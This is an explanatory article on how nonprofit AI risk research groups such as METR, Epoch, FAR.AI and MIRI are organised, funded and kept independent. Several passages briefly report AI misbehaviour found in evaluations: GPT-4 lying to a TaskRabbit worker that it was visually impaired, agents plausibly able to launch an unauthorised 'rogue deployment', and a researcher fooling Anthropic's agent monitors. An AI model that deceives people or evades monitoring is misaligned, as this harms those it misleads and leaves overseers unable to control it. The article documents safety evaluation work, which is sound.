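# Nonprofit AI risk research organisations: how they are funded, how they stay independent, and how they work with universities, companies and governments

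## What these organisations are and how they are set up

A nonprofit AI risk research organisation has no owners and studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, and whether the precautions against that harm work. A few dozen exist, most of them small. Much of their research concerns *frontier developers*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some nonprofits run technical tests on those companies' models. Others write policy proposals, train new researchers or explain the subject to the public, and several combine these jobs.

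### What the work consists of

The technical groups spend much of their time on *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. One of the best documented groups is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *34*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), METR's founder Beth Barnes described designing tests by working backwards from a story of how something very bad might happen. The team lists what a model would have to do for the story to come true, then writes tasks that a computer can run repeatedly. If the story is that a model copies itself to other machines and survives there, the list might include paying criminals for the use of servers while a government tries to prevent it. A test can't have a model deal with real criminals, so the researchers write a harmless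 substitute, which makes the test less realistic. Shortening the task makes it less realistic still, but the most faithful version could run for weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing.

Researchers usually work inside a company to assess its safeguards. Early in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), although monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once. The researcher was an *embedded assessor*, an outside researcher who works on a developer's premises for weeks or months with access to internal material. *Third-party assessment* is the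 wider term for any examination of a developer's models, safeguards or risk claims by an organisation that the developer does not own.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

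A few more terms come up when an outsider examines a company. *Access level* means how much of a model and the information about it the assessor can see, from the public interface up to the model's internals and training data. *Redaction* means removing confidential material from a report before publication. *Editorial independence* is the right to decide what a report concludes and to publish it without the approval of the company being assessed. A *conflict of interest* is a financial, personal, political or ideological tie that could bias an assessor's judgement. *In-kind support* means help other than money, chiefly computing power and the free use of models, which companies count in tokens or credits. In an appeal for donations, METR listed free model access among its conflicting incentives.

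Policy work needs fewer engineers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) specialises in it, and METR does some as well. Barnes estimated that it made up about a tenth of METR's effort in 2024, and one person did most of it. The work was largely on responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states in advance which test results would require it to add safeguards or stop building larger models. Barnes credited her team with the central idea but acknowledged that Anthropic had developed some of it independently. The MATS programme in Berkeley trains newcomers by pairing them with experienced researchers for a few months. Epoch AI publishes data on the growth of the industry. The Center for AI Safety reached a much larger audience in 2023 with a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic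 and Google DeepMind signed it.

### How they differ from their neighbours

A company's own safety team sees more than any outsider and can put its findings straight into the product, but it has to work to the product's timetable. Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that testers inside a company are always rushing to finish before the next release, whereas METR can drop a test it thinks is unimportant. She also argued that most AI safety research would go better outside the companies. Rival developers adopt a method more easily when it doesn't come from a competitor, and company security rules make it awkward to experiment with open models, which anyone can download.

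The standard objection to doing this research outside AI companies is that outsiders lack the newest models and enough computing power. Barnes thought open models were good enough for much of the research and saw no great shortage of money for chips. She was recruiting for a nonprofit when she said this, and her argument holds only while open models stay close to the best closed ones. She still thought some people should work inside the companies, both to install safeguards in the real products and to speak up if a company lies to regulators who rely on what it tells them. She doubted that employees could improve a company's culture from within, because she had watched many people try and then leave.

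A *government AI institute* is a state body that tests advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US centre known as CAISI until it became CAISSI in 2026. Wiblin suggested to Barnes that such a body would be the natural auditor of frontier models. Barnes doubted that its position was secure, because politics affects its mandate and it may not outlast an administration. She also found that companies had less at stake in working with METR, since a joint project with a government needs approval from lawyers and government-relations staff. These lower stakes make a nonprofit a convenient place to try new arrangements, but they also leave it unable to compel a company to continue them.

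For-profit evaluators sell testing as a service. Barnes named Pattern Labs, a cybersecurity firm now called Irregular, as an example of a specialist better set up than METR to deliver work to customers. She wanted METR to invent methods and judge whether other people's tests prove what they are supposed to prove, and hoped somebody else would run the tests at scale. A government might in future give that work to an *independent verification organisation*, a private company or nonprofit that it licenses or recognises to check AI developers against a standard.

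The Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI developers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has the tax status of an American trade association, 501(c)(6), and exists to serve its members' common interest, which is not a permitted purpose for a charity. Barnes described its purpose as a carve-out from antitrust law that lets competitors talk about safety and incidents. The tax status alone gives no such immunity, so the Forum still has to keep those conversations within the law.

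Advocacy groups try to change what companies and legislators do. Barnes told Filan that METR was "not an advocacy group". Borrowing a comparison from animal welfare, she said her staff were more like the people who measure the air quality in a chicken barn than the people who write angry letters about it. She wanted others to campaign and to publicly hold companies to their promises. However, METR went beyond measurement when it spent part of 2023 and 2024 urging developers to adopt responsible scaling policies.

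### How the field grew

The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It has since moved from mathematical research to advocacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. When these three began, no AI system was capable enough to be worth testing for catastrophic risk, and they did philosophy and mathematics, published open letters and made grants.

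Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in April 2021. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, a research group that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, both date from 2022. METR separated from ARC in December 2023. By then language models could write code and use the internet, and a group could hire engineers to test how dangerous they were. Two newer organisations work on other problems. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with ties to the research institute Mila, aims to build AI that is safe by design. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, works out how outside audits of frontier AI developers should run.

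Another group of institutes developed alongside these but defines "risk" differently. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018. Both see the risks of AI mostly as harms that already fall on identifiable people, such as a benefits system that wrongly cuts off a claimant, face recognition that leads police to the wrong man, or the growing power of a few companies over workers and public services. Evidence of these harms comes from systems in daily use, court files and interviews with the people affected.

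At METR, risk means the probability of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Barnes told Wiblin that when her team first thought about company safety policies, it had in mind keeping the total risk from AI below 1 per cent. Several companies would share that allowance and each would release many models, so any single release would have to stay below about 0.1 per cent. By 2025 she no longer expected the world to keep to such a limit, and spoke of reducing the risk from 30 per cent to 20. These figures are one expert's judgement rather than estimates from past cases, and Barnes described the error bars as gigantic. Because the two ideas of risk differ, METR asks developers for their unreleased models, while an institute concerned with present harms has more use for the records of a system that a council or an employer has already bought.

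### Legal forms

Most of the American groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, or projects of such a charity. This status exempts an organisation from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, the organisation may not campaign for or against candidates and may lobby only within limits. A stand-alone charity has a board of directors and no shareholders. The directors usually elect their own successors and can vote to close the organisation. If they close it, the remaining money must go to another charitable purpose. Tax officials and the state's attorney general can intervene against abuse, but no outsider routinely votes on who sits on the board.

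FAR.AI is set up this way. Its transparency page includes its application for tax exemption and its Form 990 for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Form 990 is the return that most tax-exempt organisations must file every year, and it lists income, spending, the names of the directors and the pay of the best-paid staff. The news organisation ProPublica keeps a public collection of these returns, with METR's under *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Charities may generally withhold their donors' names from the public copy, and the return for a given year can appear as late as the following November, so the form is a poor guide to who currently funds the research. FAR.AI also publishes its whistleblower policy, which lets employees go to any board member if they find their supervisor or the chief executive the wrong person to approach. This matters in a small organisation, where a complaint may well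 concern the chief executive.

New groups often begin without being legal entities. Under *fiscal sponsorship*, an established charity legally houses a project, receives its money and is responsible for it. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund and incorporated that October, so tracing its first year requires reading the Fund's tax return as well as its own. IAPS is still a project of Rethink Priorities, a think tank in California that sponsors it and runs its operations. IAPS's *Governance* states that IAPS answers to the board of Rethink Priorities. A sponsored project may have its own advisers, but the sponsor's directors hold the legal power. They can end the arrangement, subject to any contract they signed, and they report the project's money in the sponsor's return. Sponsorship gives a new team payroll, accounts and tax-exempt status from its first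 day, but makes it dependent on a charity it does not control.

A university centre has even less autonomy. It has a director and perhaps an advisory board, but the university employs the staff, holds the grants and can shut the centre without asking any outside body, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute. Universities publish accounts for the whole institution, so the finances of a centre of twenty people are hard to identify.

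Some teams start inside a host organisation and later spin out. Until then, the host's board governs the team and can disband it. Afterwards, the new organisation has its own directors, bank account and filing duties, and the former host has no special say over it.

A few organisations later become companies or set one up alongside the nonprofit. Charitable assets have to stay charitable, so a charity cannot simply give its assets to investors. It can sell them to a new company at a fair price, or create a company and keep a stake. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a profit-making arm in 2019 and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with the nonprofit keeping about a quarter of the shares. A public benefit corporation is a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its shareholders ordinarily choose the board and can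 vote to sell or dissolve the firm. If it is privately held in the United States, it does not have to publish anything comparable to Form 990.

Apollo Research, a London group known for testing whether models deceive their users, may not be a nonprofit. Wiblin counted it among the independent nonprofits in 2025, but it now sells a product for monitoring AI agents. That doesn't settle its legal form, because charities can sell services too. FAR.AI, for example, charges developers for consulting. Apollo's status depends on whether it has shareholders who could one day take a profit. The 2025 description doesn't prove that it has none, but readers can check its status in the corporate register.

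### From ARC Evals to METR

METR is an example of a spin-out. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and joined ARC, where she and Christiano began to work out what a responsible developer should test for and promise. ARC then did mainly theoretical research, but its evaluations team, ARC Evals, was soon dealing directly with companies. OpenAI invited the team to test GPT-4 before release, as part of a wider programme of outside testing, and Anthropic gave it early access to Claude. In one widely reported trial, GPT-4, under the researchers' supervision, hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight. The team concluded that neither model seemed able to copy itself and become hard to shut down.

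On 19 September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, describing the move as the end of an incubation period, and on 4 December it took the name METR. Barnes likewise told Filan that the team had gradually turned into "a real organization". We can infer some practical reasons for the separation. An evaluations team needs engineers, paid testers, confidentiality agreements with companies and secure handling of unreleased models, while a small group of theorists needs little beyond salaries. The team also benefits from a board that oversees no other programme.

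Since the separation, METR has been a charity with its own annual return. In April 2024 Emma Abele moved from president to executive director, and Barnes became head of research. Barnes was running the organisation again by 2025, and METR's *Beth Barnes* lists her as founder and chief executive. Chris Painter, who did most of the policy work in 2024, testified to the US Senate as METR's president in September 2026. Besides its leadership and a policy team, METR now has 25 technical researchers and engineers and seven operations staff, according to its public staff list.

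METR's independence from ARC gave it no authority over the companies. Barnes said bluntly in 2024 that METR had no mandate for access and no power to tell developers what to do, and that nobody should assume it was an auditor that would raise the alarm. She described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as research collaborations. METR has since published pre-release evaluations of particular models and reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which is closer to what people had wrongly assumed it was doing in 2024. It still needs the developer's agreement to get access.

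### Hiring against company salaries

METR's staff have to judge safety arguments made by some of the best-paid engineers in the world. METR told potential donors that these arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how a company trained its model. It therefore wants to hire people who might otherwise work for AI companies, and has to compete with those companies on pay.

Barnes told Wiblin in 2025 that METR roughly matched the cash that AI companies pay but could not match the shares. She guessed that it would need to pay something approaching ten times as much to rival the equity that companies offer some candidates. A charity has no shares to give, and US law forbids it to pass its surplus to insiders. It can therefore compete only through salary, which must be reasonable for the job.

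The advertised salaries are far above what most people expect of a charity. In 2024 METR offered research engineers between $180,000 and $420,000 a year. In June 2026 it advertised a research post with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. Two months later the range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* was $286,000 to $503,000. The jobs differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the bottom of the research range rose by 39 per cent between the first two adverts and the top by only 7 per cent. In *Careers*, METR still promises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, but base salaries leave out shares, which give the companies their advantage.

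Money was only part of METR's difficulty in hiring. Companies have large recruiting departments that take candidates to dinner, criticise competitors and make offers that expire within a day. Barnes said METR had faced all of these tactics, but she did not want to copy them. Some fairly senior candidates turned METR down because they wanted more senior mentors, whereas METR had hoped they would mentor others. Even ordinary senior software engineers were hard to find. Barnes thought a small organisation was a better place to learn for people who like responsibility early, but she conceded that it would not suit anyone who wanted a quiet life.

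In 2025 she said the shortage was more of people than of funds. According to the appeal to donors, growing the team was the central constraint, but fundraising also limited recruitment "to some degree" because pay at the companies was rising. At these salaries, a shortage of people is hard to distinguish from a shortage of funds. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Between March and June of that year, it hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer, and took on several of its contractors as employees. METR attributed the hires to strong interest from candidates and its donors' generosity.

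## Where the money comes from

METR pays its high salaries out of donations, and most of the other organisations also depend on donations. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists 11 funders whose giving adds up to about $554 million for 2025 and an expected total of nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another to distribute.

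| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders together | $29 million | at least $50 million |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gave about 72 per cent of the 2025 total. If the forecasts hold, its share will fall to about 56 per cent in 2026 even though its giving more than doubles.

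### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple still provide most of its money. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people. The $400 million in the table covers a broader category. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

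Coefficient's staff usually look for projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. A staff member investigates a possible grant and recommends it, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

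The large grants run for several years. Redwood Research, a technical group in Berkeley, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Some gifts let one person decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records one such gift of $6 million to RAND, a large American research institution, whose president, Jason Matheny, put it into the centre named in the title.

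Coefficient regards staff time as the main limit on its giving. That favours large grants, since a $20 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $200,000 one.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. It chooses which applicants to fund through a method it calls the S-Process, short for "simulation process". An applicant first needs a Speculation Grant, a quick advance from one of several people Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. Most of this money arrives within a month of approval. The applicant then enters a round that SFF staff expect to last six to eight months.

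During the round, outside evaluators called recommenders study the applications. For each one, every recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the organisation has already received. A recommender might value the first $200,000 highly because the group would otherwise close, but see little use in another $500,000. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much of his money he would like each to direct. Software combines the curves and calculates how much each applicant would receive. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their curves and run the software again, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

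An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't need the support of a majority of recommenders. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders, with six in the main track and three each in the "fairness" and "freedom" tracks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received a recommendation of $572,000, of which $538,000 came from the freedom track. METR's $548,000 was more evenly spread, with $192,000 from the main track, $265,000 from freedom, $15,000 from fairness and $76,000 from a simulated recommender that averages all the others.

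The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds totalling $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.3 million, although it had expected to give between $10 million and $20 million. Organisations have to apply again for each round, and the recommenders change, so a good result one year does not guarantee another the next.

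Since 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has offered part of its money as matching pledges, under rules set out in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. The applicant states how much it wants as an ordinary grant, how many dollars it wants from SFF for each dollar it raises elsewhere, how much it hopes to raise and by when. Suppose a group asks for $35,000 outright and a two-to-one match on $50,000 of outside gifts. If its total recommendation in the round is $100,000, it receives $35,000 as a grant and can claim the other $65,000 by raising $32,500 from other donors. It claims the matching money each quarter by sending SFF copies of the acknowledgments it gave its donors. Tallinn's own money doesn't count as an outside gift, even if it arrives through another organisation.

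Asking for a matching pledge improves an applicant's chances. The software estimates how much value the outside donations would add and raises the recommenders' curves for that organisation in proportion. This method assumes the pledge brings in the outside money, but the rules also accept gifts that donors had already promised or that they made without knowing about the match, so some of the money would have come anyway.

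A match of this kind backed MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. That was enough to claim the full $1.6 million from SFF, but the combined total was well short of MIRI's $6 million goal. Almost a third of the donors' money came on the last day of the year.

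### Pooled funds, the Audacious Project and single donors

Many rich people want to give to this field but have no staff to choose between projects. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, draws up a plan for each donor and recommends grants. It also runs funds that pool money from several donors, and its staff decide where that money goes. METR has received money from these funds and from those of Effektiv Spenden, a similar German organisation.

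Smaller funds give faster and in smaller amounts. Manifund, an online platform, lets chosen individuals award grants on their own judgement, sometimes within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants totalling about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager started in 2023, looks for funding gaps that need to be filled at short notice.

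The Audacious Project, hosted by TED, the nonprofit behind the TED talks, backs a small set of large proposals each year. Its members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. The ten proposals chosen in 2024 included work on school meals and methane reduction, as well as Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the total for Canary was about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR. This was METR's first funding on an institutional scale, and it came through donors better known for work on health, poverty and the environment.

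A single donor can change an organisation's finances within weeks. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraising goal, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave it $10 million, nearly three times what the whole fundraiser had brought in, including matching funds. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but instead it roughly tripled its reserves.

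The Future of Life Institute received a much bigger windfall in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital tokens that it valued at about $665 million. That is more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined. A gift of this size frees an organisation from having to satisfy a foundation every year or two, but it also removes one of the few outside checks on a charity whose directors choose their own successors.

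### Free models and paid work

Companies support the field partly in kind. METR has accepted no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. The value of such help is hard to find out, since free use of a model may not appear on Form 990, where charities do not count donated services as revenue. A company can also end the help at any time. Organisations can instead buy computing with a donor's money, as Epoch AI could after Coefficient gave it $600,000 for that purpose in July 2026.

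Some organisations also sell their work. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the European Union's regulator for advanced AI. Epoch has done paid projects for AI companies, investment firms and public bodies, and tries to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that its donors do not subsidise its customers. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, because it expects them to gain most if AI advances quickly, which is also when it thinks its work would matter most.

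### What losing a funder would do

Epoch AI publishes donations of $70,000 or more, so outsiders can work out how much it depends on Coefficient. Its *Funders* gives amounts for gifts totalling $50.1 million between June 2022 and October 2026. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that, or 96 per cent. Tallinn, directly and through SFF, gave more than half of the rest.

Coefficient's latest payment, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost exactly a third of the $68 million it has promised over three years, so it is probably the first annual instalment. If Epoch AI spent it all in a year and the next instalment did not arrive, Epoch would probably have to dismiss most of its staff or find another very large donor within months. Excluding one grant of unstated size, the other donors on the list gave $746,000 in the twelve months to October 2026, enough for about 12 days at that rate of spending.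 Contract income and savings would help, but Epoch lists its customers without saying what they paid.

METR was less exposed to the loss of a single grant in its first year as a separate charity. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a digest of public filings, shows revenue of $13.6 million, spending of $8.2 million and a largest grant of just over $4.5 million. Without that grant, a third of its revenue, METR would still have taken in about $9.1 million, enough to cover its costs. Impala dates these figures to 2025, but they are almost certainly from 2024, because the surplus equals METR's entire net assets, as it would in a charity's first year. The digest also lists Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among the sources of grants. Both pass on other people's money, so one person could be behind more than one grant.

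METR's commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 were more than five times its revenue in that first year. METR argues in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. The supporters it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It does not name Coefficient, but its list is incomplete.

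Funders can fail to pay grants they have promised, a risk that became clear to the field in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund. The fund gave away money that Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February of that year and planned to give at least $100 million by December. By September it had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of its promised grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

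Organisations that had already received money from FTX could also lose it, because US bankruptcy law lets those who manage a failed company's estate sue to recover some of the payments it made before it collapsed. Recipients had to decide whether to spend the money, set it aside or give it back. The Alignment Research Center, where METR's team then worked, said it would return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and in 2023 the estate's lawyers went to court to get records of the payments.

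Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost their grants. The total from SFF's rounds more than doubled in 2023, although a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organized $9.6 million of it. This support helped the affected groups but made the field more dependent on the two remaining donors.

Donors can also lose wealth in ordinary market falls. MIRI thought a fall in cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced its donations, because donors with cryptocurrency wealth had given it substantial support in boom years.

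### Funds that mix public and company money

Most of these organisations prefer not to take money directly from companies. A shared fund puts a third party between the company and the researcher, but how well this protects the researcher's independence depends on who the third party is.

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. The fund now holds more than £27 million. The British government, other public bodies, foundations and companies have contributed, and Amazon's cloud division supplies computing. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. The institute chooses projects with outside expert reviewers, and OpenAI said its money would fund more of the projects they had already vetted, without affecting how they chose. A public body therefore decides which researchers get grants, but it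 also needs the companies' cooperation for its own tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, administered the grants at first, with advice from a committee of outside experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. Since then the companies' own association has managed a fund for research on their products, a weaker separation than in the Alignment Project.

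### Fortunes made at AI companies

People who build AI systems may be the next large source of gifts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Many of these donors may prefer global health or animal welfare to AI safety. A charity that receives shares in a private company also usually has to wait to sell them until the company allows a sale or lists on a stock exchange, and the price may have changed a great deal by then.

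Coefficient Giving is preparing for a "potential wave" of new donors, though it doesn't know how much they will give or when. It wants organisations to be large enough to use the new gifts well. It argues that they need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years. This is one of its reasons for spending so quickly.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has already started funding AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it will give $250 million to the field in 2026, under a team led by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. Not every organisation accepts money from these sources. METR refuses gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, which rules out the richest new donors in the field for as long as they work at those companies.

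### Whether a small circle of donors narrows the research

Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money and Tallinn supplies SFF's. Moskovitz and Tallinn are also among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the S-Process but plans to run it four times a year. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in 2022 that wealthy donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had drawn AI research towards imagined superintelligent machines and away from the harm existing products do.

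People who share the donors' worries also have reason for concern. Researchers soon learn what a dominant funder likes, and they have few other places to seek money for an idea that its staff find unconvincing. Coefficient also influences the field before anyone applies for a grant. Its staff consider it part of their job to help create organisations they think ought to exist, and they encourage existing grantees to come back with bigger plans. If they have misjudged which problems matter, much of the field will make the same mistake.

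The funders say they would welcome other donors. For years few others would pay for this research, and Coefficient has been looking for more donors to work with. It also tries to allow for different rates of AI progress. One of its teams plans for extremely powerful AI arriving within a few years, while the others work on themes that would also matter if progress were slower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed its matching pledges to bring in other donors and make its grantees more independent. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists organisations that the fund's recommenders think could use more money than Tallinn is giving.

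SFF's tracks were a more direct attempt to bring in other views. It planned $2 million to $4 million each for the fairness and freedom tracks in 2025, but the freedom recommenders directed $14 million and the fairness recommenders $1.8 million. Either the fairness recommenders saw less worth funding or Tallinn gave their judgement less weight, and the published totals don't show which. In both cases, the process can broaden what gets funded only as far as Tallinn wants.

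It is hard to measure how much research the field has missed, because projects that never found a funder leave few records. METR's list of supporters is evidence that a well-known group can raise large sums outside the circle. A new group without METR's reputation has fewer options. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, but it paid out only about $3 million in 2025.

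## Rules on conflicts of interest, and what payment does to judgement

Donors can influence which questions a nonprofit studies, but the companies it assesses have a more direct interest in its answers. Many of the groups that examine frontier developers have therefore published rules about what they will accept from those companies, and the rules differ most on whether the groups may take a fee.

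### The written rules

METR, which judges frontier developers' models, refuses company money and now also turns down gifts from those developers' employees. In an earlier appeal for donations, it was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR also promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it hasn't removed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes a test from METR's full policy. Staff list every potential conflict of interest that people working on an assessment have, and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is demanding because it covers the appearance of bias as well as bias itself, but METR's own staff decide what the reasonable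 person would think.

IAPS refuses money from any for-profit organisation, so it would turn down a bank or a chip maker as well as OpenAI. It also refuses other funding that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. But it accepts individual donors, and its published rule does not exclude those who work at AI companies.

AVERI openly takes such gifts. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That motive is plausible, since an employee who wanted leniency would be unlikely to fund a campaign for audits. But many of these employees probably own shares in their employers, and an institute that relies on them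 has a reason not to offend them. Another funder, the AI Underwriting Company, may have the opposite interest, because an insurer could gain if audits became normal. Brundage expects insurers to press AI companies to accept audits.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies, universities and civil society groups set up, accepts corporate money. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft gave it multi-year grants at the start. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*, its main corporate funding is always a charitable contribution to general costs, which the company can't tie to a project or exchange for a service. This prevents a company from buying a particular report, but not from ending its support after a report it dislikes.

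### The case for charging

Two of the technical groups think companies should pay. According to *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, because free work would subsidise them with donors' money. It limits income from these developers to 10 per cent of its annual revenue, so it could lose all of that income and survive. It also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from this consulting, and to make clear in its publications which research clients paid for and which was independent.

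Apollo Research generally asks for fair market pay from the companies whose models it tests. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like older ones, and that people who do this work deserve fair pay. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation. Apollo's published clauses set no upper limit on income from one customer.

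OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation, either as direct payment, free or discounted use of its models, or both, though some decline it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results, which is much better than making it conditional on them. OpenAI also argues, correctly, that assessors need stable funding.

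A promise to pay an assessor whatever it finds covers only the current assessment. An assessor that publishes an embarrassing finding still gets its fee but may not get another contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this dependence to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. Its audit fee did not formally depend on approving the accounts, but it still had good reason to keep Enron happy.

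### FrontierMath

An undisclosed payment caused trouble for Epoch AI in January 2025. In November 2024 it had released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. At about the same time, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which was the first public sign that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

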